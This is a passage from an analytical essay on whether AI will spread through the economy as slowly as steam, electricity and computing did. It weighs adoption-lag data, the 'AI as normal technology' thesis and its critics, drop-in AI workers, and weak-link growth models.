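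Nobody can observe the hidden assets directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer them from how far a firm's stock market value exceeds what its recorded assets would explain. But investors also pay more for a firm with a monopoly, and some of the technology companies that stand out in such data have considerable market power. The mechanism is convincing, but the 15.9% estimate could easily be too high.

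The J-curve also does not explain all of the delay. In the example, customers actually get fewer goods for two years. Better statistics would show that the firm had not become less efficient, but the extra output would not arrive any sooner.

### How long countries have waited

Case studies cannot show whether delays of this length are normal, so Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they find that countries start using a technology 45 years after its invention on average. Since records of first use are poor, they estimate the starting date from how use grew afterward. Growth is steep at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply probably started recently.

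The average adoption lag of 45 years is less relevant to great powers than it sounds, because most of the 166 countries were far from the technological frontier. In the 2008 version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted steamships about 25 years after their invention in 1788, Japan after 113 years and Nigeria after 171. The average also excludes the time after first adoption, when most of the delay with electrified factories occurred.

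The lags have shrunk steadily. For every ten years later that a technology was invented, it took 4.3 fewer years to reach the average country. This trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so faster diffusion began long before the internet. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. A selection of their average lags shows the trend and its exceptions.

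| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The trend toward shorter adoption lags is probably somewhat exaggerated. The data end in 2023, so they cannot show a 40-year lag for a technology from 2009. The average also leaves out countries that have yet to adopt the technology, whose longer lags would raise it.

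Countries differ in how intensively they use a technology, as well as in how late they adopt it. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* charts landline telephone calls, relative to the size of the economy, in countries from the United States to Burkina Faso. The lines look like a single curve shifted sideways and up or down. The sideways shift is the adoption lag, and the vertical shift is the intensity of use. Fink and colleagues found that, on average, developing countries use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced countries do. The figure is about 46% for electricity and 24% for cars.

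For 4G it is 135%, which Fink and colleagues take as evidence that poorer countries are leapfrogging richer ones. But they count everyone who lives within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they have a phone. A country can build masts quickly and still make little productive use of them.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the ranking of countries by level of adoption is very similar from one technology to the next. This fits Ding's idea of a general capacity for diffusion, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that rich countries can afford more of everything.

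### Were the slow cases typical?

The first premise of the argument about AI is that complementary investment explains these delays. Steam, electricity and computing might support this premise only because of how scholars chose them. All three became famous cases because they transformed the economy so slowly that the delay was a puzzle.

Whether general-purpose technologies always spread slowly depends partly on how economists separate one technology from another. They do not agree on a list, and David and Wright complain that some lists have grown to include more revolutions than history could contain. Some economists count the internet separately, which gives at least one example of a general-purpose technology that spread across the world within a few years. Others treat it as a late stage of computing, so its rapid spread becomes part of a longer process that began in the 1940s.

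Fink and colleagues date personal computers, mobile phones and electric cars all to 1973, yet the electric car took 37 years to reach the average country in their sample and the other two took 14. Mobile phones let people do something they already knew how to do, and they did not need a wire to every house. Electric cars needed much better batteries and places to charge them, and they had to compete with petrol cars that already worked well. Solar power did not require anyone to reorganise an office, but it spread even more slowly, mainly because the cells were too expensive for decades.

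Most of the fast technologies could use complements that already existed. Oxygen steelmaking replaced one kind of furnace in an industry that already had ore, rolling mills and customers. Early internet users connected through telephone lines and computers they already had for other reasons. 4G operators could put new equipment on existing masts and sell the service to existing mobile customers. These cases give the first premise some support because they suggest that technologies spread quickly when their complements exist, but they don't support a rule that diffusion must take decades.

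Even a technology that is adopted quickly can be slow to raise productivity. An office could connect to the internet in an afternoon, but a retailer that wanted to sell online also needed warehouses, delivery contracts and a way to handle returns.

The need for complementary investment explains the delay well for electricity and fairly well for computing. It explains the delay less well for steam, because the steam engine itself was inadequate for a long time. Prices and technical shortcomings also slowed electricity and computing, so the need for complementary investment was a major cause of the delays but not the only one.

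### Four causes of delay

"Complementary investment" covers very different activities, and a new technology might speed up some but not others, so it is more useful to sort the causes of delay into skilled mental work, physical capital, institutional permission, and waiting for information that comes only from using the technology.

| | Steam | Electricity | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled mental work | Designing efficient engines | Redesigning machine tools and factory layouts | Writing software, redesigning procedures, training staff |
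| Physical capital | Mines, railways, ships | New factories, power stations, cables | Computers and data networks |
| Institutional permission | Watt's patent, Acts of Parliament for railways | Regulation of power companies | Opening the internet to commercial traffic |
| Information from use | How engines performed in daily service | Which gains came from a new layout | Which procedures improved with a computer |

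Knowledge gained by using a technology is the easiest to overlook. In the 1890s, salesmen sold electric motors as a way to save coal, and nobody promised the larger gains. An engineer at a motor manufacturer recalled that the first buyers discovered those gains for themselves once the motors were running. Such knowledge takes a long time to acquire, but others can copy it quickly. David and Wright think British factories could catch up so quickly after Parliament set up a national electricity board in 1926 partly because they could learn from the Americans' mistakes instead of repeating them.

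The four causes mattered to different degrees in different cases. If every American manufacturer in 1901 had had unlimited free engineers, toolmakers would have redesigned their lathes sooner, and more owners would have seen the benefits of a new layout and scrapped an old mill early. But the main ideas behind unit drive were already in print, and most factories still took about another twenty years to adopt it. They would have needed new buildings and cheap power in any case. Free engineers would probably have saved some of the forty years, but not most of them.

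In 1984, computers were getting cheaper every year without any help from the American businesses that bought them. Those businesses mostly lacked software, workable procedures and people who understood both. Supplying these would have helped them much more than similar help would have helped firms adopting earlier technologies. Even then, a bank with a perfect new accounting system would have had to run it alongside the old one for a while before anybody trusted it with the accounts.

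## The argument that AI will spread at the same pace

The slow diffusion of earlier technologies is weak evidence about AI unless AI needs the same kinds of investment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that it does in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, as powerful tools that people kept under control and took decades to absorb. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, and Narayanan has since compared its eventual effect to that of the Industrial Revolution.

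Like Ding, they rely on the history of electrified factories. But they also look for causes of delay in AI itself, at each step between a laboratory result and a change in the economy, so their argument could hold even if the historical comparison failed.

### Four stages, each with its own limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. The software examples below come from *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan's keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The last example is a guess about the future.

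| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Better language models | Computing power, cost, researchers' attachment to popular ideas |
| Products | Coding agents | Trials in the real world, unwritten knowledge, data that organisations will not share |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to use agents for serious work | The time people need to change habits and learn the risks |
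| Adaptation | Companies write their own software instead of buying it | Changes in organisation, law and professional rules |

At the product stage, developers have to turn a general ability into something that works in a particular job. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and a lost game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could expand road trials only as fast as safety allowed. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay by Second Thoughts, describes this as a limit set by deployment cycles, since developers have to use each version in the field to collect training data for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most high-stakes work to be more like driving than chess. They add that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten,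 so developers may have to repeat the cycle in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

This is probably the least secure of the limits. The essay drew a reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research and soon transforming the world. The reply points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The need for enormous amounts of road data therefore comes from a weakness of current AI, not from driving itself, and a system that learned from as few examples as a person does could go through the cycle much faster. Regulators might still want years of evidence before they trusted such a system, although they license teenagers after a short test.

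Adaptation is the slowest stage because it often requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are clear. In the lecture, Narayanan said that adaptation takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

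Earlier technologies were delayed by the need for skilled mental work, physical capital, permission from institutions, and information that could only come from using them. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on the last two and very little on a shortage of engineers, so their argument is harder to answer than Ding's. A capable AI might do an engineer's work, but it cannot change a liability law through intelligence alone, or know how patients will respond to a drug before anyone has taken it.

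### Evidence from high-stakes decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor's most direct evidence that caution slows AI down comes from their earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*. It lists about 50 ways in which organisations use statistical predictions about individuals to make decisions about them. For example, courts estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and welfare agencies estimate whether a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems used decades-old techniques, mainly regression on a few hand-picked variables. More complex methods such as random forests were rare, and none of the systems used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion lags decades behind innovation in such decisions. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in untested situations.

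They illustrate the danger with a tool from Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems. The tool predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

The sepsis tool's failure is good evidence that testing before release can't replace experience in use. It is weaker evidence that institutions are cautious, because hospitals had already installed the tool by then.

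The list of 50 uses has a different problem, which is that complex methods often predict what will happen to a particular person little better than a simple regression does. In those cases, a court loses almost nothing by keeping its old formula, and the lag reflects how little the newer methods would improve its predictions. Many factory owners likewise lost little by waiting for a better steam engine.

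### Why faster progress would leave the forecast unchanged

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". Benefits and harms come mainly from deploying AI, and faster research shortens only the first of four stages. Suppose the methods for some use of AI take three years to develop, a product takes two more, early adoption five and adaptation twenty. The whole process would take thirty years, or twenty-seven if researchers found the methods overnight.

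They also argue that automation changes which work is valuable. Once a machine can do a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. AI that could do every job that exists today might therefore still leave people plenty of work, and its effects would reach different sectors at different times.

In the lecture, Narayanan applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He said a company might achieve this and still not have AI that thinks like a person, transforms the economy or counts as superintelligence. Clinical trials, for example, can need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing in a laboratory can replace them. He therefore rejects the idea that the first country to reach a capability milestone will get the economic rewards. He thinks current models could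 already transform the economy, but the slow work of fitting them into it still has to be done.

The arithmetic holds only if the other three stages still take as long when methods improve, and people who expect AI to carry out its own complementary investment deny this. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the *Guide* that many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems, so better technical design can't remove them. That is plausible for a drug trial but much less plausible for writing a training manual.

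In the *Guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their thesis, nor a breakthrough make anyone more sceptical of it. If better AI does not count against the thesis, it is hard to see what would. They also admit that it can seem "almost tautological". Nobody disputes that AI has to be deployed before it has effects, but the claim that deployment and adaptation will take decades could be wrong.

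Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if someone develops and deploys strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a decade. They said so in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), a joint statement with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper.

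This is a fair test, but its result will come too late to help a government that has to choose a strategy now. The lecture suggests an earlier test. If adaptation takes decades and has barely begun in software, a software industry thoroughly reorganised around AI by 2030 would be strong evidence against the thesis.

AI capabilities have already advanced faster than both camps expected in some respects. The joint statement predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but by late 2026 AI had proved several famous open conjectures in mathematics. Those proofs also weaken Narayanan's claim in July that language models were nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity, which was one of his reasons for thinking that humanlike AI is far off. They are little evidence of how fast AI will spread, though, because AI can prove a conjecture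 without any organisation changing how it works.

### How the thesis has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main claim but become more careful about self-improvement. In their 2025 essay, they treated the speed of progress in methods as not directly relevant to AI's impact. Five months later, in a footnote to the *Guide*, they conceded that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave self-improvement as the example.

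Narayanan and Kapoor concede that self-improvement would make the thesis less likely to be true. They therefore allow some chance that a sufficiently capable system could remove the bottlenecks itself, since self-improvement would not weaken the thesis if better AI could do nothing about them.

In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat the bottlenecks as things that people can change. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than capability does. But they criticise people who cite clinical trials as a bottleneck without looking for solutions, and ask whether computer simulation and new regulatory processes could make drug testing faster. On this view the length of the delay depends partly on policy, so a forecast of "decades" assumes that governments do not get much better at reform. They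 also announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which plans to measure progress towards self-improvement and study how fast AI is spreading. This work could eventually make it possible to test the thesis sooner.

### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong adopters. Courts, insurers and hospitals are among the most cautious organisations, and it thinks the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" for several hours in 2025 after an untested update. X briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and people kept asking it factual questions.

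The reply also argues that language models bypass the institutions that slowed the older systems. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion by typing a question. A San Francisco Bay Area doctor who co-wrote the reply describes entering a treatment plan and asking whether the AI can see anything missing. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many people use AI at work against company policy. The AI Futures Project thinks this is possible because people can consult a conversational system much as they would a human assistant, without needing an IT department.

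The point about access is convincing, and Narayanan and Kapoor's 50 uses don't count against it, because none was a tool that an individual could simply start using. Whether aggressive adopters set the pace depends on how big they are and whether they can take business from everyone else. If firms that produce a tenth of national output doubled their productivity, later growth would depend on the other nine tenths. An advertising agency that ignores AI may lose its clients within a year or two, but courts have no competitors, and patients rarely choose a hospital based on its software.

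The AI Futures Project focuses less on national output than on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, none of which has to wait for hospitals or schools to adopt AI first. The companies matter most in its scenario because they could use AI to speed up AI research.

Kapoor and Narayanan have accepted a version of this point for people who use AI to do harm. The journalist Derek Thompson had agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly, but not about its dangers. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their case about misuse never depended on slow diffusion, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. A government's own hackers don't have to wait for slow organisational adoption either, but Narayanan's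 case against racing for a milestone covers only the economic rewards.

### Using AI and reorganising work around it

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the figures on doctors and lawyers by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". They use "deployment" to mean that a product is available, and "diffusion" to mean how many people use it, for how long and for what. Fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI added them.

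The *Guide* cites an American Medical Association survey of doctors, which also found that a majority used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The 76% in the AI Futures Project's reply dates from about the same time, so the two surveys almost certainly measured different things. "Clinical decisions" might cover anything from looking up a dose to choosing a treatment. Neither figure measures whether hospitals treat more patients or treat them better.

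A doctor who checks every plan with a chatbot may well make fewer mistakes, but the appointment takes as long as before and the hospital employs the same people. If both sides in a legal dispute use AI to write longer filings, the lawyers produce more but neither client is better off. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work of making software. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a team's output would rise by half at most. To gain more, a company would have to change how it decides what to build and how it takes responsibility for the result.

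Part of this disagreement is over what "spread" means. The AI Futures Project says that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever, while Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, says that people are adopting it "in the most normal way imaginable". Both can be right, because the number of people who have started using AI has grown very fast, while depth of use, which matters more for national productivity, has grown much more slowly.

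The factual disagreement is about whether AI that learns and adapts as well as the best people would still have to wait for organisations to change. In the joint statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* side accepts that before strong AGI, AI will spread fairly gradually, as industries hand over tasks once they trust the systems and have built workflows around them. They add that AI might stop behaving like a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI. The two sides therefore largely agree about the systems of 2025, and slow adoption of those systems does not favour either side.

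Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has proposed a way to measure how quickly AI spreads. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he defines the diffusion gap as the time from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies a gap of decades, while the AI Futures Project's implies a far shorter one. Nobody can measure the gap yet, because no AI system can do 90% of those jobs.

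## Whether AI that replaces skilled workers removes the cause of delay

Every earlier general-purpose technology needed skilled people to apply it, and a shortage of them delayed its spread. An AI system that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs could do this work itself. If the shortage caused most of the earlier delays, we can learn little from history about how fast such AI will spread.

### What counts as a drop-in worker

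A drop-in worker can take over a whole skilled job without any redesign of the work around it only if it can handle the parts that nobody wrote down, such as noticing that an order makes no sense and ringing the customer. It has to work through the email, files, meetings and software that the staff already use, and learn the employer's habits from about as much instruction as a person would need. It must also cost less than the person, or few employers will use it.

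The difference between a drop-in worker and a tool shows when an employee resigns. A firm with a tool has to recruit someone else to use it, while a firm with a drop-in worker just starts another copy. The same model might be a drop-in worker in a translation agency and only a tool in a hospital.

Even an AI that could replace a skilled worker would not be useful immediately. A manager has to decide to hire a new employee, who then often takes months to become fully productive. But thousands of firms can go through those months at the same time.

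### The comparison with a skilled immigrant

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people who expect AI to take decades to spread should compare it to a well-educated, enterprising immigrant rather than to earlier technologies. New technologies take decades to work their way into an economy, but such immigrants take weeks or months, because they look for opportunities and work out how to use them. Byrnes says an ordinary technology needs people who know how to use it and people who decide to use it. AI that did nearly every part of a job better and more cheaply than a person would not need the first group, because it could step into existing roles. It could even do without the second, because it could found companies, build factories and reinvest the profits.

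Byrnes does not think anyone has built such AI yet, and expects it to require a new kind of learning algorithm. His argument is about what would happen after someone builds it.

The comparison with skilled immigrants is a good answer to the claim that every new technology must wait for a generation of trained users, but it also suggests some limits. Skilled immigrants often find *a* job within weeks, but a foreign surgeon may need years to requalify, and hardly any immigrants run a bank's trading desk within a month of arriving. Unlike an AI system, an immigrant also has hands, can sign a contract and can go to prison for fraud. And an economy that absorbs one newcomer in weeks could not absorb fifty million that quickly, because each needs equipment, which for AI is mainly chips and electricity.

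Many AI researchers seem to expect a long delay even for AI that can do everything. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey whose median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only by 2116. That 69-year gap would be longer than the wait for the electrified factory. Employers would seem to have little reason to wait that long to use machines that were better at everything, unless the law or the public stopped them. However, the survey answers are not very stable. The date for full automation was 2164 in the previous survey, and changes of wording can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

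### How much of the delay AI could remove

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a technology takes *T* years to spread, and a share *s* of that time goes on skilled mental work. If AI does this work *k* times faster and everything else takes as long as before, the new lag is

*T*<sub>new</sub> = *T* (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

With *T* = 30 years and *k* = 100, the lag falls to about 3.3 years if skilled mental work makes up 90% of the original lag, but only to about 15 years if it makes up half. The table shows how many years of a 30-year lag remain.

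| Share that is skilled mental work | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.9 | 21.1 | 21 |
| 50% | 16.5 | 15.2 | 15 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The share of the delay that comes from skilled mental work matters much more than how fast AI does that work. Once AI is ten times faster than people, further speed hardly helps unless skilled mental work makes up nearly all of the delay. Computer scientists call the same result Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster.

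Nobody has measured, for any technology, what share of the delay was time spent on skilled work. For the electrified factory it was probably below half. If it was a third, engineers who worked a hundred times faster would have cut the forty-year delay to about 27 years. The share was probably higher for computing, and AI might resemble computing, since it reaches customers through machines and networks they already have.

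The formula also assumes that the activities making up the lag happen one after another, but in practice they overlap. If a company trains its staff while builders put up a new factory, faster training does not open the factory any sooner. However, cheap mental work may shorten the other activities too. An owner who knows exactly how much a new layout will save may scrap the old mill sooner, and a better application may get through a planning office faster. This effect could be large, and is the main reason to think the table's figures for the lower shares are too pessimistic.

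### How much of this work AI already does

In 2026 AI began to do some complementary work on a large scale, including replacing old programs. Old software is an obstacle to almost any new computer system, because companies depend on programs that few people still understand. Replacing such a program used to be so slow and risky that most companies put it off. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Anthropic's model Claude rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in a different programming language. One engineer supervised Claude, which converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days.

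*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer led most of the work with support from a team, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which makes the rebuild only three to seven times faster in calendar time. In the lag model, making 90% of the 30-year delay pass five times faster would still leave about 8.4 years.

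AI can make it possible to do work that would never have been done without it, as well as speed up work that would otherwise have been delayed for years. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

Rewriting a program is an unusually favourable case, however, because the old program shows what the new one should do and engineers can test the two against each other. A hospital that wants to reorganise its admissions around AI has no finished version to copy. Bun and GitHub also belong to companies, Anthropic and Microsoft respectively, that sell AI and employ many people who know how to use it.

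The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, which came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human judges decide whether each AI result is at least as good as the professional's.

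In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The best score rose to 15.8% by July 2026 and 41.3% in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the rise up to July came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety, which helped to develop the index, reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that the testers added a second agent to criticise the first one's work and raised the leading model's budget from the usual $50 per project to $150. Employers can do the same, so the improvement still matters for adoption.

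At a score of 41.3%, almost six in ten projects fall below professional standard, and it is hard to predict which ones. The Center for AI Safety found in July that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. The models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and at testing a fast-moving video game. An employer therefore can't rely on how long a job takes people to decide whether to give it to AI.

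Each project also comes with a written brief and all the files it needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test closer to ordinary employment. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

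Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (cited in Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). By late 2026, then, AI could do a lot of work that complements skilled workers, but it could not yet simply replace them in most jobs. However, the best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so a ten-year strategy can hardly assume that this limit will last.

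### Weak links in the economy

Even if drop-in workers arrive and firms hire them quickly, national output might rise much less than one would expect, because most goods and services need many different tasks, and the scarce ones hold back the rest. Economists call these scarce tasks weak links. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, extra work on one task is useless without extra work on the others, as a left shoe is useless without a right one. If σ is between zero and 1, extra work on one task helps a little, but even an infinite amount of it leaves total output finite.

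The arithmetic is simple when σ is 0.5. Suppose half of all tasks produce an amount *a*, and the other half produce *b*. Total output is then

*Y* = 1 / (½ × 1/*a* + ½ × 1/*b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, output is 1. If AI then makes the first half of the economy's tasks free, *a* grows without limit and 1/*a* approaches zero, but output only doubles, to 2.

This assumes that the people who used to do the first half of the tasks now do nothing. If they all moved to the second half and did it equally well, *b* would double too, and output would reach 4. But retraining an insurance clerk as a nurse takes years, so some of the delay that drop-in workers removed from firms would reappear in the labour market.

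The next table shows how many times its old level output would reach for other values of σ.

| σ | Half of tasks free, workers stay idle | Half of tasks free, workers move | Nine tenths of tasks free, workers stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 10 | 215 |

The economist Charles Jones makes the best-known recent case for weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of his illustrative calculations. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and raises national output by only 19%. The formula gives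 that result when σ is 0.2 and the displaced workers do nothing else. With σ at 0.5, the same AI would double output, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly.

Some evidence suggests that σ is low. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set it at 0.3. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in general lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the figure for individual tasks must be lower. They add that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if computing became plentiful while the tasks around it stayed scarce. However, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 and note that some estimates are below 1 and others above it.

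Jones and Tonetti's model also gives a reason fast adoption might not raise productivity at first. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost about the same, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no more tasks after 1950. They counted the tasks by querying ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic", so the exact figure deserves little weight.

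If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, the model projects growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, because the last weak links, the tasks machines still can't do, limit growth until they are automated too.

Critics mostly accept that weak links slow growth but disagree about the timing. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% because it expects AI to take over the remaining tasks sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks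 if automation advances fast enough.

Historical evidence supports Jones's mechanism but does not establish the dates. Earlier machines each took over a limited set of tasks, and people moved to the others. A computer that became a million times faster at arithmetic still could not write a letter. AI that learned new jobs as people do could take over the next weak link itself, at least where the work is not physical.

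Korinek and colleagues show that change can be very fast even with weak links. In their extreme scenario, which they do not offer as a prediction, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. National output is then 32% higher than it would be without AI, and growth reaches 15% a year, even though they assume no advances in robotics. They apply the same elasticity between instances of one task as between different tasks, so contracts that people still review hold back the gains from contracts that AI reviews. That is reasonable while only some firms trust AI, but less so for a drop-in worker, because a firm that trusts AI with one contract could soon give it the rest.

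Most forecasters expect much less growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including economists and AI company employees, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year, about half a percentage point above standard forecasts.

Weak links limit how much AI adds to output, while the lag model concerns how long that takes. They are easy to confuse because both produce disappointing statistics. A country could put drop-in AI workers in every office within three years and still grow slowly because it had too few electricians. More electricians and robots would help such a country, but training more AI engineers would not. Weak links also slow benefits more than harms because, as Jones points out, damage to one link can break the whole chain.

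### Weak links inside a job

The same problem occurs within a single job. In an O-ring process, one bad step ruins the result however good the others are. The economist Michael Kremer named his theory of this kind of production after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

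Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, output is the product of the tasks' qualities, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of the worker's performance on each equals the share of the day spent on it. A worker who splits the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the first task with a quality of only 0.4, the worker can spend the whole day on the second, and output is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Output rises by 60%, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did.

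This helps explain why AI can be useful long before it can replace anyone. Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers can earn more under partial automation, because the tasks that remain become more valuable. Counting the tasks in a job that AI can do therefore overstates how many workers it will displace.

How much time AI saves also depends on the order of the tasks. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several neighbouring steps in a row before a person checks the work. Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person ten minutes, so that it takes 50 minutes without AI. AI does its steps almost instantly, but a person needs eight minutes to check the work each time AI hands it back. If AI can do only the first, third and fifth steps, the person spends 20 minutes on the other two and 24 minutes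 checking, for a total of 44 minutes. If AI can do all five, the person checks once and the job takes eight minutes.

AI that improved steadily would therefore bring small savings for a long time and then a very large one. Firms and economists that extrapolated from its first results would underestimate it. The example assumes that one check at the end is enough, but whether it is depends on how often AI makes mistakes and how much they cost.

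### What a capable newcomer still lacks

A drop-in AI worker would remove the need for trained users, but unwritten knowledge, access to data, liability and physical capital could still delay its adoption. Some of these obstacles seem likely to last longer than others.

Unwritten knowledge slows human recruits too. Every new claims handler has to learn which rules the office ignores and which customers exaggerate. If AI could learn such things on the job, one copy could pass them to all the others, and the firm would pay for the training only once. AI that can't learn this way needs skilled people to write the knowledge down first, which brings back the old delay. Unwritten knowledge is therefore mostly a limit on current AI, because a drop-in worker is by definition able to learn on the job.

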